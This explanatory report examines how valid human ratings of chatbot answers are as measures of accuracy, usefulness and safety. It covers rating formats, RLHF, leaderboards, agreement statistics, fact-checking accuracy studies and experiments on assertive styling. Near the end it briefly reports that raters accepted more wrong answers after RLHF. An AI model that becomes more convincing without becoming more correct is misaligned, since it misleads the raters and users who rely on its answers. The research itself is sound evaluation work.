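# Validity of human ratings of language model outputs for truthfulness and safety

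## What raters are asked to judge, and when a rating is valid

Human ratings are people's judgments of answers from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rater, who may be a paid crowdworker, an expert or an ordinary user, reads an answer and records how good, accurate or safe it is. Developers train models on these ratings, rank models by them and cite them as evidence that a model is safe to release. These uses assume that a rating reflects a property of the answer, but it may instead reflect the impression the answer makes on the rater. An answer that reads well can make a good impression even when it is wrong.

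In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether rice left on the stove since lunch is still good for dinner. The answer is friendly and well organized, with advice to reheat the rice until it steams and a tip for keeping it moist. But it also includes the false claim that cooked rice keeps for eight hours at room temperature. Food safety agencies set the limit at one or two hours, because some bacteria survive cooking and produce a toxin that reheating does not destroy.

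A rater who does not know this could reasonably give the answer 5 out of 5 for usefulness, since it settles the question and adds practical advice. She could also give it 5 for accuracy, since nothing looks odd, and a "yes" for safety, since it contains no insults, weapons or crime. If she looks the figure up, she will lower the accuracy score, but raters differ in how much. She may fail the whole answer for one false sentence, or take off a point because the other sentences are true. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people rate the faithfulness of summaries, is named after the second habit. Her usefulness score will also drop, because a user who follows the advice may fall ill, and the answer no longer looks safe for the same reason.

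### Formats and uses

In a preference comparison, the rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Some forms also record how much better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training with ratings, describes five-point and eight-point preference scales. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater cannot rate the answers as equal.

Raters can also score a single answer, commonly from 1 to 5. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) used a nine-point scale with some points defined. Workers with experience in an occupation gave a 1 to a draft that needed complete rework and a 7 to one that was just good enough to use without edits. A yes/no question, such as "Is this answer safe?", covers one property at a time.

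*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared two rating formats. One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes and harm, was present. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. An overall rating leaves the rater to decide how much each fault matters, and nobody can tell from the single number how the rater weighed them.

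The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from raters and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they score many of the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model toward the high-scoring ones. Because the reward model learns from the raters' preferences, it also learns their mistakes. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reinforce correct results directly. Lambert says RLHF helps largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

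Ratings are also used to rank models on leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows a user two models' answers and collects a vote. In their paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that scores each language model so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a later leaderboard that also uses Bradley–Terry.

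Safety evaluations also use human ratings, with people scoring how harmful a request or an answer is. The stakes can be high. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance for AI agents all rest on benchmark scores. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 13.0% used human ratings at least in part, while 17.1% used another language model as the judge. Human ratings also matter in the second group, because developers commonly choose a judge model by how well it agrees with people.

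### What an answer feels like and what it is

Raters can judge some properties of an answer from its text alone, but others, such as accuracy, depend on facts outside the text. Tone, detail and the rater's existing beliefs affect how accurate an answer seems, but its actual accuracy depends on whether its claims are true, which a source can usually settle. A verification item therefore requires the rater to check a claim against a source, while an ordinary accuracy item requires only an impression. Raters who check facts are still often wrong, and the gold label, meaning the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score raters, can also be wrong.

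Usefulness is harder to judge from the text alone. An answer that is clear, complete and pleasant to read feels useful, but whether it is useful depends on whether the person then does better, for example whether the program runs, the letter gets a reply or the student passes. Measuring usefulness therefore requires data on outcomes, ideally from a trial that assigns some people to work with the AI system and others to work without it. The choice of outcome also matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores can rise through superficial fluency or verbosity, with no gain in the skill that the trial was meant to measure.

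Raters can interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If those three disagree about an answer, they may share the same values but be answering different questions.

Safety ratings have the weakest standard to be checked against. A rater can see whether an answer is rude, alarming or explicit, but not how it will affect the people who read it. Even knowing those effects wouldn't fully settle whether the answer is safe, because people disagree about what counts as harm. No expert can settle whether a joke about a religion is harmful the way a food scientist can settle the rice case. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions contested,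 and they name harmlessness as an example. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) argues that the target of evaluation is even vaguer for open-ended systems, because their makers design them for no particular use.

A reasonable reply is that how an answer feels to the rater is sometimes what matters. Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction the ultimate end-to-end metric. If a leaderboard is presented only as showing which answers users like, votes measure that almost directly, and users can say whether they liked a poem without checking a source. The problem comes when someone treats the same votes as evidence that the winning model is more truthful or safer.

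### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which raters, or repeated ratings by the same person, agree. Validity is the degree to which a rating reflects the property it is meant to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Those scores are unreliable, so they cannot be valid measurements of anything about the greeting. The case is extreme, but when a PRISM rater scored two near-identical items, the scores differed by 15 points or more about one time in five. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give perfectly consistent scores that are still invalid, because they measure something other than what the developer intended.

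Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or ideology, and several recent papers argue that AI evaluation should borrow their methods. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instrument (for ratings, the form, the instructions and the choice of raters), and the numbers. It criticizes machine learning researchers for often going straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Crowdworkers then have to supply the missing definition themselves, and their definitions may contradict each other. For example, a form with only the question "Is this answer safe?" leaves "safe" undefined.

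Writing the definition down also lets outsiders dispute the choices in it. In one example, Wallach and colleagues define text that demeans social groups by a list of linguistic patterns. They then consider that people with disabilities might object to the list because it leaves out calling them "inspirational." Few raters would flag that word unprompted.

Valid ratings should agree with other sound measures of the same property and predict outcomes that depend on it. They should also have discriminant validity, which is the degree to which items meant to measure different properties do measure different ones. If scores for accuracy, usefulness and safety always rise and fall together, raters may be reporting one general impression three times. The usual suspected cause is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences judgments of separate properties. Hosking and colleagues saw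 signs of it when they showed raters answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors, even though being irrelevant to the prompt does not make an answer's facts less true.

Bean and colleagues found some evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test captures the concept it names, in 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Wallach and colleagues argue that for systems in wide use, it is no longer enough that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. Whether human ratings work well enough is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for accuracy and safety.

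### Statistics of agreement

Researchers often report agreement between raters as their main evidence of quality. Four statistics recur:

- The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, and researchers compute it either for a single rater or for the mean of several.
- Cohen's kappa shows how far two raters agree on categories beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
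- Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, copes with missing ratings, and can count a near miss on a scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one.
- Gwet's AC1 also corrects for chance, but it estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on how common each category is.

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently, which matters for safety ratings because most answers are safe. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Both call 92 safe and 2 unsafe, and they split on the other 6, three each way, so they agree on 94%. Both statistics are calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Each rater calls 95% of answers safe, so for kappa, chance agreement is 0.905 and the result is only 0.37. For AC1, chance agreement is 0.095 and the result is 0.93. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods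 for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe this "kappa paradox" and call it inappropriate to apply the verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial," to AC1. Hosking and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, and neither figure can be compared directly with a kappa from another study.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated 14 studies in which people coded texts. Agreement between people averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which he picked to cover the main kinds of failure, and 26 of them reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance.

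Even high agreement among raters would not establish that their ratings are valid. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech on a set of items. The models agreed well on the item about violence, with an alpha of 0.758. Yet a statistical model of the raters showed that the item's response options did not work as an ordered scale, so a higher option did not consistently mean a more hateful comment.

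### Quality, style and noise

A simple equation shows how raters can agree and be wrong:

rating = true quality + b × style + noise

True quality is the property the rating should measure. Style means visible features such as length, formatting or a confident tone, and b is the number of points raters add per unit of style. Noise is chance variation between ratings. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, builds a general model of judging panels from the same parts.

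If the noise in people's ratings is independent, averaging the ratings of n people reduces the noise variance to 1/n of what it was. Averaging does not reduce the style term, because it is the same in every rating. An error like this, which most raters make in the same direction, is a shared bias.

When raters share a bias, adding more of them can make the wrong result more likely. Suppose a false answer deserves a 3.0, but raters like its style and give it 3.8 on average. A true answer deserves a 3.5 and gets 3.5 on average. If random noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the false answer gets the higher average score about 58% of the time with one rater per answer, 86% with 25, and 98% with 100.

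Raters differ in how much they like a given style, and averaging their ratings removes some of the resulting bias, but less when the raters are more alike. Arbuzov splits the bias into a part common to all judges, which averaging cannot remove, and a part that varies between them. If the varying parts correlate at ρ, averaging k judges reduces them only as much as averaging k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges would. Twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 are equivalent in this respect to 1.1 independent judges. The noise in their average rating falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks precise but is almost as biased as a single member. A company that trains all its raters on the same examples may well be creating such a panel.

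When judges agree, the label may be correct or the judges may share a bias, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking label quality, keeps both possibilities open and uses the balance between them to decide whether to collect more evidence.

Another approach is to estimate the style term and subtract it. LMSYS (2024), the group then running Chatbot Arena, added four features to its ranking model: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, much like b in the equation. This corrects only for the features in the model, so the effect of a confident tone or a compliment to the user stays in the score. Correcting for length is also problematic because a longer answer sometimes contains more true information.

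The equation makes ratings look better than they are in one respect, because it treats noise as unbiased. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Some of this link could be an artifact of the scale, because a rater who puts most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, the link is a reason to doubt that careless ratings cancel out.

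How much a shared bias matters depends on how the ratings are used. Giving every answer the same bonus does not change a leaderboard's ranking, but it does change the share of answers that clear a pass mark, and safety evaluations usually report a share. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 set-ups with language models as judges. Most ranked answers somewhat as experienced workers did. But the workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the share the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

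### The ceiling that reliability sets

Noise also limits how valid a rating can be. A rating is the sum of a stable part, which is the average it would approach if the rating were repeated endlessly, and noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the stable part. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, as is classically assumed, the correlation between a rating and its stable part equals the square root of the reliability. An outside property such as true accuracy can correlate with the rating only through the stable part, so its correlation with the rating cannot be higher than that. For example, a reliability of 0.30 allows a correlation of at most √0.30, or about 0.55.

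More ratings raise the ceiling. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look in pictures, the ceiling is 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Averages can still be unreliable if each rests on few ratings. Lyu and Thompson split the raters for each occupation into two halves, compared the halves' average scores and found a reliability of 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. They caution that this ceiling depends on the classical assumptions, and that the reliability figure mixes disagreement between raters with differences between the tasks each half saw.

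The ceiling is easy to misread as an estimate of validity. The stable part of a rating is quality plus b × style, so a reliability statistic counts shared taste as signal. Suppose that quality and the style term are uncorrelated and each contribute a variance of 1, and that noise contributes 2. The reliability of one rating is then 2/4 = 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.71, but the correlation with true quality is only 0.50. As more ratings are averaged, the reliability and the ceiling both approach 1, but the correlation with true quality approaches only 0.71.

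## How accurately raters check facts, alone and with help

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires testing them on claims with known answers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They paid 475 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies, to judge whether the sentences were accurate.

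The raters worked under favorable conditions. They judged one sentence at a time, saw the answer it came from, could search the web and had to pass a short quiz before they started. The researchers told them to put quality before speed, and they spent a little over two minutes on each sentence. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

Individual ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, and the most common rating was right for 80.6% of sentences (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same wave). An AI checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro was right for 87.7% of sentences. The checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict.

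Voting helped less than it would have if the raters' mistakes were independent. Five independent raters, each with a 75.1% chance of judging any sentence correctly, would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the raters shared a bias, with most of them misjudging some of the same sentences.

The 75.1% figure depends partly on the scoring. The gold labels were the majority verdicts of three raters from a pool trained in fact verification. The researchers reviewed some of these labels and found them very accurate, but any remaining mistake counts against a crowd rater who was right. They also counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, so the raters' definite verdicts were right somewhat more often than 75.1% of the time.

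Raters from the same pool did better in a later wave, still without help. Single ratings were correct 82.7% of the time, and majority votes 85.8%. By then many raters had practiced on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Weaker raters may also have dropped out, which would raise the average without anyone improving. Either way, the accuracy of human raters depends on which people a company hires and how long they have done the work.

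Most of the difficulty in checking facts is finding out what is true. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two authors scored model answers against an answer key and agreed on 92.5% of the 120 answers they both scored. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students had no answer key when they judged 200 claims written by language models, and they agreed on only 73.0%. At least one person is wrong in every disagreement, so the students' average accuracy was at most 86.5%.

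### Wrong answers that raters accept

Overall accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one. The false positive rate measures only the first, as the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. This rate matters most when someone cites ratings as evidence that a model is truthful.

Medical advice illustrates how much this rate can vary. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 lay people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and fever in a child. The advice was accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five. Overall, participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate in 75% of cases. They also agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate in 23% of cases, and were neutral in another 19%. Only 11% accepted the inaccurate advice about heartburn,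 but 36% accepted the inaccurate advice about headaches.

The authors themselves decided which advice was accurate, and no clinician checked their decisions. They had also asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice. Deliberate errors may be easier to notice than those a chatbot makes when asked for a correct answer.

An older experiment found a much higher rate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave lay participants answers from GPT-3, released in 2020, that physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of doctors' own answers. However, an answer could fall into the low group because most of the physicians had marked its accuracy as "maybe," so many of these answers were probably doubtful or incomplete rather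 than plainly false. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues also found that people often accepted wrong answers when checking the outputs of other early models.

The two rates, 23% and 87%, are too far apart for either to be a general estimate of how often people accept wrong answers. That depends on how easy the errors are to spot, so a rate measured on one set of errors may not apply to another.

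Raters with medical training also disagree about factual errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compares ChatGPT with physicians on questions about drug treatment, three evaluators read the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%, so an estimate from one evaluator would have depended heavily on who was chosen. Krippendorff's alpha for these judgments was 0.486, which the paper describes as insufficient. The three agreed much more on which answer was better, with an alpha of 0.943, and each preferred the physician's in at least 97% of cases. The expert also found the most errors in the physicians' answers, and may have caught more mistakes or applied a stricter standard.

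### Specialists and hidden known-answer claims

Specialists can struggle even in their own fields when the text is long and technical. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this on deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI agent compiles from many online sources. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in areas such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers then sampled 40 claims per report, favoring claims central to the argument or flagged as doubtful by an automatic checker.

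The researchers already knew the correct verdict on about a quarter of the items. The specialists could not tell these known-answer claims from the rest, so the results show how well they checked during ordinary work. The true claims were narrow and had a citation, and a language model and then a person had compared them with the cited source. The researchers made the false claims by altering real sentences from the reports. In a report on antibiotic resistance, for example, they swapped the credits of two papers. Elsewhere they changed "about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300, and described one of several factors in language learning as the primary factor.

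Planting errors makes gold labels much easier to obtain. Checking a technical claim from scratch can take hours, while the person who planted an error only has to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the verdicts.

On their first pass, without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They had reported high confidence, and they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

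The specialists' score mostly measures how many planted errors they caught, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set were planted errors. Their 39% error rate is therefore not an estimate of how often they misjudge ordinary claims. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the specialists recognized all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. Among the claims that the researchers had not altered to be false, 27.0% were unsupported. If the specialists caught these natural errors at the same 53% rate and again recognized every true claim, they would be right about 87% of the unaltered claims, while still accepting nearly half of the false ones. Natural errors could be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

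Huang and colleagues also found reasons to doubt gold labels in older datasets. Their AI checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and in 12 of these cases the dataset's own evidence did not support its label. For ExpertQA, whose labels come from experts, other experts judged 30 of the disputed sentences again without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the AI checker on 28. These audits covered only cases where the checker disagreed with the label, so they could not find cases where both were wrong in the same way.

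### Showing raters an AI checker's work

AI checkers often outscore raters, so showing raters a checker's findings might help them. Jain and colleagues tried this on the sentences where their checker's confidence was lowest, measuring confidence as the share of its runs that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time.

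Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated these hard sentences along with some easier ones. One group had no help. Another saw a "debate," which presented two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The rest saw different parts of the checker's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the hard sentences. "No clear change" means the difference from the unaided group was not statistically significant.

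| What the raters saw | All hard sentences | AI checker right | AI checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two groups) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
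| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84%, better | Worse |
| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The study gives two accuracy figures for the unaided group, 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in the text. The lower figure fits the breakdown, which averages to about 67.4% (0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5). Quoted evidence therefore raised accuracy by about six percentage points, or four if the chart is right.

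Raters in three groups showed over-reliance, meaning they followed the AI assistant's verdict when it was wrong and so did worse than people without help. All three groups saw a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score. For the group that saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts, the published averages imply an accuracy of about 45% when the assistant was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help. This group gained nearly 15 percentage points when the assistant was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The gains and losses almost cancelled because the assistant was right only slightly more often than wrong on the hard sentences.

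The researchers had tried to prevent this. The interface warned raters in several places that the output could be misleading, and the confidence score was fairly well calibrated, so a low score meant that the checker was often wrong. In a separate test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but unaided accuracy on the hard sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. Raters who saw verdicts and reasoning still relied on them too much.

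Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that raised accuracy when the checker was right without lowering it when the checker was wrong. A plausible reason is that raters who see quotations but no verdict have to draw their own conclusions, and the quotations may be useful even when the checker has misread them. But the overall improvement is not strong evidence by itself, because its p-value was 0.023 and one such result among nine kinds of help could easily arise by chance.

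A second experiment supports this result. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of these answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

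Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. But the group with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only about 70% were right. The published averages imply that this group caught roughly 41% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% for the group with the article and 81% for the group with the paragraphs. They were just as confident, and they were also the fastest, taking 25 seconds per answer compared with 46 for the group with the article.

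The design made the explanations unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given. A model instructed to check the answers would presumably mislead raters less. Even so, the experiment shows that when most answers are right, raters can become much worse at catching errors while their overall accuracy hardly changes.

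In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The sample is too small for this difference to mean much, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

AI help looks much better in *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation. At every level of education, people judged claims more accurately with help from a language model, and more accurately still when they could also search the web. One unaided group scored 58.3%, while the assisted groups scored between 74.3% and 85.0% without web search. The claims were not chatbot answers, but the result is compatible with the others. If people follow a checker most of the time, they gain when it is right much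 more often than they are. Jain and colleagues also found that on the full set of sentences, where their checker was right 87.7% of the time, raters with AI help were more accurate than those without it. They were not more accurate than the checker, so a developer would have done better on the full set to use its verdicts alone.

### Dividing the sentences between raters and AI

Human raters can still improve accuracy if they judge only the sentences where the AI checker is less confident. Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the raters could also see search results and quoted evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%.

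The evidence may account for little of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unaided ratings behind the 89.3% came from the first wave, while the 91.3% came from a new round open to everyone who had taken part before, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may have helped. When they compared practiced raters in the later wave, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without. They also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably makes the combined figures slightly too high.

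In that later wave, practiced raters who worked alone were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences. Showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the checker's full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. If a company tests an assistant on new raters and keeps using it as they gain experience, the assistant could therefore end up making their ratings less accurate.

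The benefit of dividing the work was more consistent. Combined human and AI ratings were more accurate than the AI checker alone in both waves, because people's accuracy fell less than the checker's on sentences that were hard for the checker. The method depends on the checker having lower confidence when it is wrong, because sentences it rates with high confidence never reach a person.

### Specialists as auditors

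In Huang and colleagues' audit-then-score procedure, an AI agent checks each claim and compares its verdict with the current label. If the two differ, the agent submits its reasons, and a specialist changes the label only if those reasons are better than the existing ones. The agent is scored after the labels have been revised.

The specialists did one round without help and then three rounds of audits, each with a stronger agent. They knew that both the agents and their own labels could be wrong. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

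In the first audit, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the specialists ended up more accurate with its help than either had been alone. Specialists who had been wrong switched in 80% of the cases where the agent was right, and those who had been right kept their verdict in 83% of the cases where it was wrong. They over-relied on the agent less than the crowd experiments might suggest. The specialists had committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's, which earlier research on decision aids, cited by Jain and colleagues, found to reduce over-reliance.

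The specialists corrected none of the errors they shared with the agent, because there was no dispute to audit when both gave the same wrong verdict. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims in that round.

Much of the rise to 90.9% probably came from better AI proposals, since accuracy went up each time a stronger agent took over. When agents audited each other without people, they also scored higher than either had alone, and a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the auditor's skill matters less than the evidence available, and that further progress depends on stronger checkers finding more evidence.

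But we can't tell from the experiment how much the agents helped, because the specialists also rechecked the same claims round after round, and no comparison group did so without AI. Rechecking alone might have exposed some errors. And because most hidden claims were false, anything that made the specialists more suspicious would have raised their score, even if they also began to reject true claims. The clearest evidence that the specialists contributed something is their score of 80.4% in the first audit, which is well above what they would have scored by adopting all of that agent's verdicts.

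### How rater error distorts a model's measured error rate

Developers often use ratings to estimate how many of a model's sentences are false. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on both true and false sentences, and they check 1,000 sentences from a model, of which 100 are false. They mark 75 of the false sentences as false, but also 225 of the 900 true ones. The model appears to have 300 false sentences, or 30%, when only 10% are false.

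A model with 5% false sentences, half the first model's rate, would appear to have 27.5%. The ratings would therefore show only a slight improvement. Because the measured gap is smaller, a developer would need about twelve times as many sentences as with perfect raters to distinguish the two models with the same statistical certainty.

In general, let p be the true share of false sentences, m the false positive rate and r the share of true sentences that raters wrongly reject. The share that raters mark as false, q, is then

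q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r

If m and r are known, the formula can be solved for p:

p = (q − r) / (1 − m − r)

With q = 0.30 and both error rates at 0.25, this gives 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, the correct answer. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. It works only if raters do better than chance, which means m + r is below 1.

The correction is very sensitive to r when false sentences are rare, because most of the rejected sentences are then true. In the example, where r is really 0.25, the developer's estimate would rise from 10% to 18% if she believed r was 0.20, and fall to zero if she believed it was 0.30.

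Help from AI changes m and r, and therefore the measured error rate. The averages in Irons and colleagues imply different values of m and r for each of their three groups. With those values, a model that gives 10% false answers would appear to have an error rate of about 16% when raters have the full article, 22% when they have selected paragraphs and 6% when they have the AI explanations. A company that gave its raters such explanations could report a large drop in errors without changing the model.

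A more serious problem arises if m differs between models. Suppose a third model also has 10% false sentences, but they are more convincing, so raters accept half of them instead of a quarter. Its apparent error rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 27.5%, the same as for the model with half as many errors. There is some evidence that this happens. Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges and found that the wrong answers of more accurate models were generally harder to catch. Wen and colleagues found that human raters working under a time limit accepted more wrong answers after a model had gone through RLHF.

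A developer who wants to correct for rater error therefore has to measure m and r separately for each model, and again whenever the raters or their tools change. The developer can estimate both by hiding claims with known answers among those the raters check, if there are enough true and false ones. The 120 planted errors in *DeepFact* are well suited to measuring m, but the set has only 23 true claims. If r is around 0.25, its standard error with 23 claims is about nine percentage points, nearly twice the size of the mistake that turned 10% into 18%.

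## Experiments on style, confidence and flattery

If raters miss more errors in one model's answers than in another's, writing style is a likely reason. Ordinary ratings cannot confirm this, because style and truth vary together. A confident answer may be rated accurate because raters like confidence or because its confidence is justified. To separate the two, researchers change only how an answer sounds and check whether judgments of its truth change. They are trying to measure b in the equation rating = true quality + b × style + noise.

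The cleanest experiment holds truth constant by wording the same answer to the same question in different ways. This works for short answers, such as option B in a multiple-choice test, which stay right or wrong whatever explanation surrounds them. Longer texts are harder to restyle without changing their content. A cautious version, for example, tends to make fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. For longer texts, researchers therefore have to check the accuracy of each version carefully and compare the raters' verdicts with the results.

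### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues first had crowdworkers check answers for ten kinds of error: harmful content, language mistakes, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the prompt and self-contradiction. The first three were rare, so the style experiment covered the other seven, including factual errors. The answers came from 2023 models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, which summarized news articles, described products and explained how to do things.

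The researchers added one of four hidden instructions to most prompts, telling the model to do one of the following: answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well; give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer; use simple words, as if for a child; or use long words and technical terms. One group of crowdworkers gave the 1,500 answers overall ratings, and a second marked errors. A third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and these ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers then checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves.

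The table shows how many answers each side marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the authors | Faulty answers the crowd accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | at least 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | at least 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | at least 91% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | at least 80% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | at least 76% |

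The last column is a lower bound on the false positive rate, calculated from the other two. If 24.6% of the assertive answers were faulty and the crowd marked 2.2% of them as faulty, it accepted at least 91% of the faulty answers, and more if some of the answers it marked were sound.

The crowd's accuracy ranking of the cautious, unmodified and assertive answers was the reverse of the authors' ranking. A developer who relied on the crowd would have picked the assertive version as the most accurate, though the authors ranked it last. Complex language did not have this effect. The crowd found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the authors found somewhat fewer.

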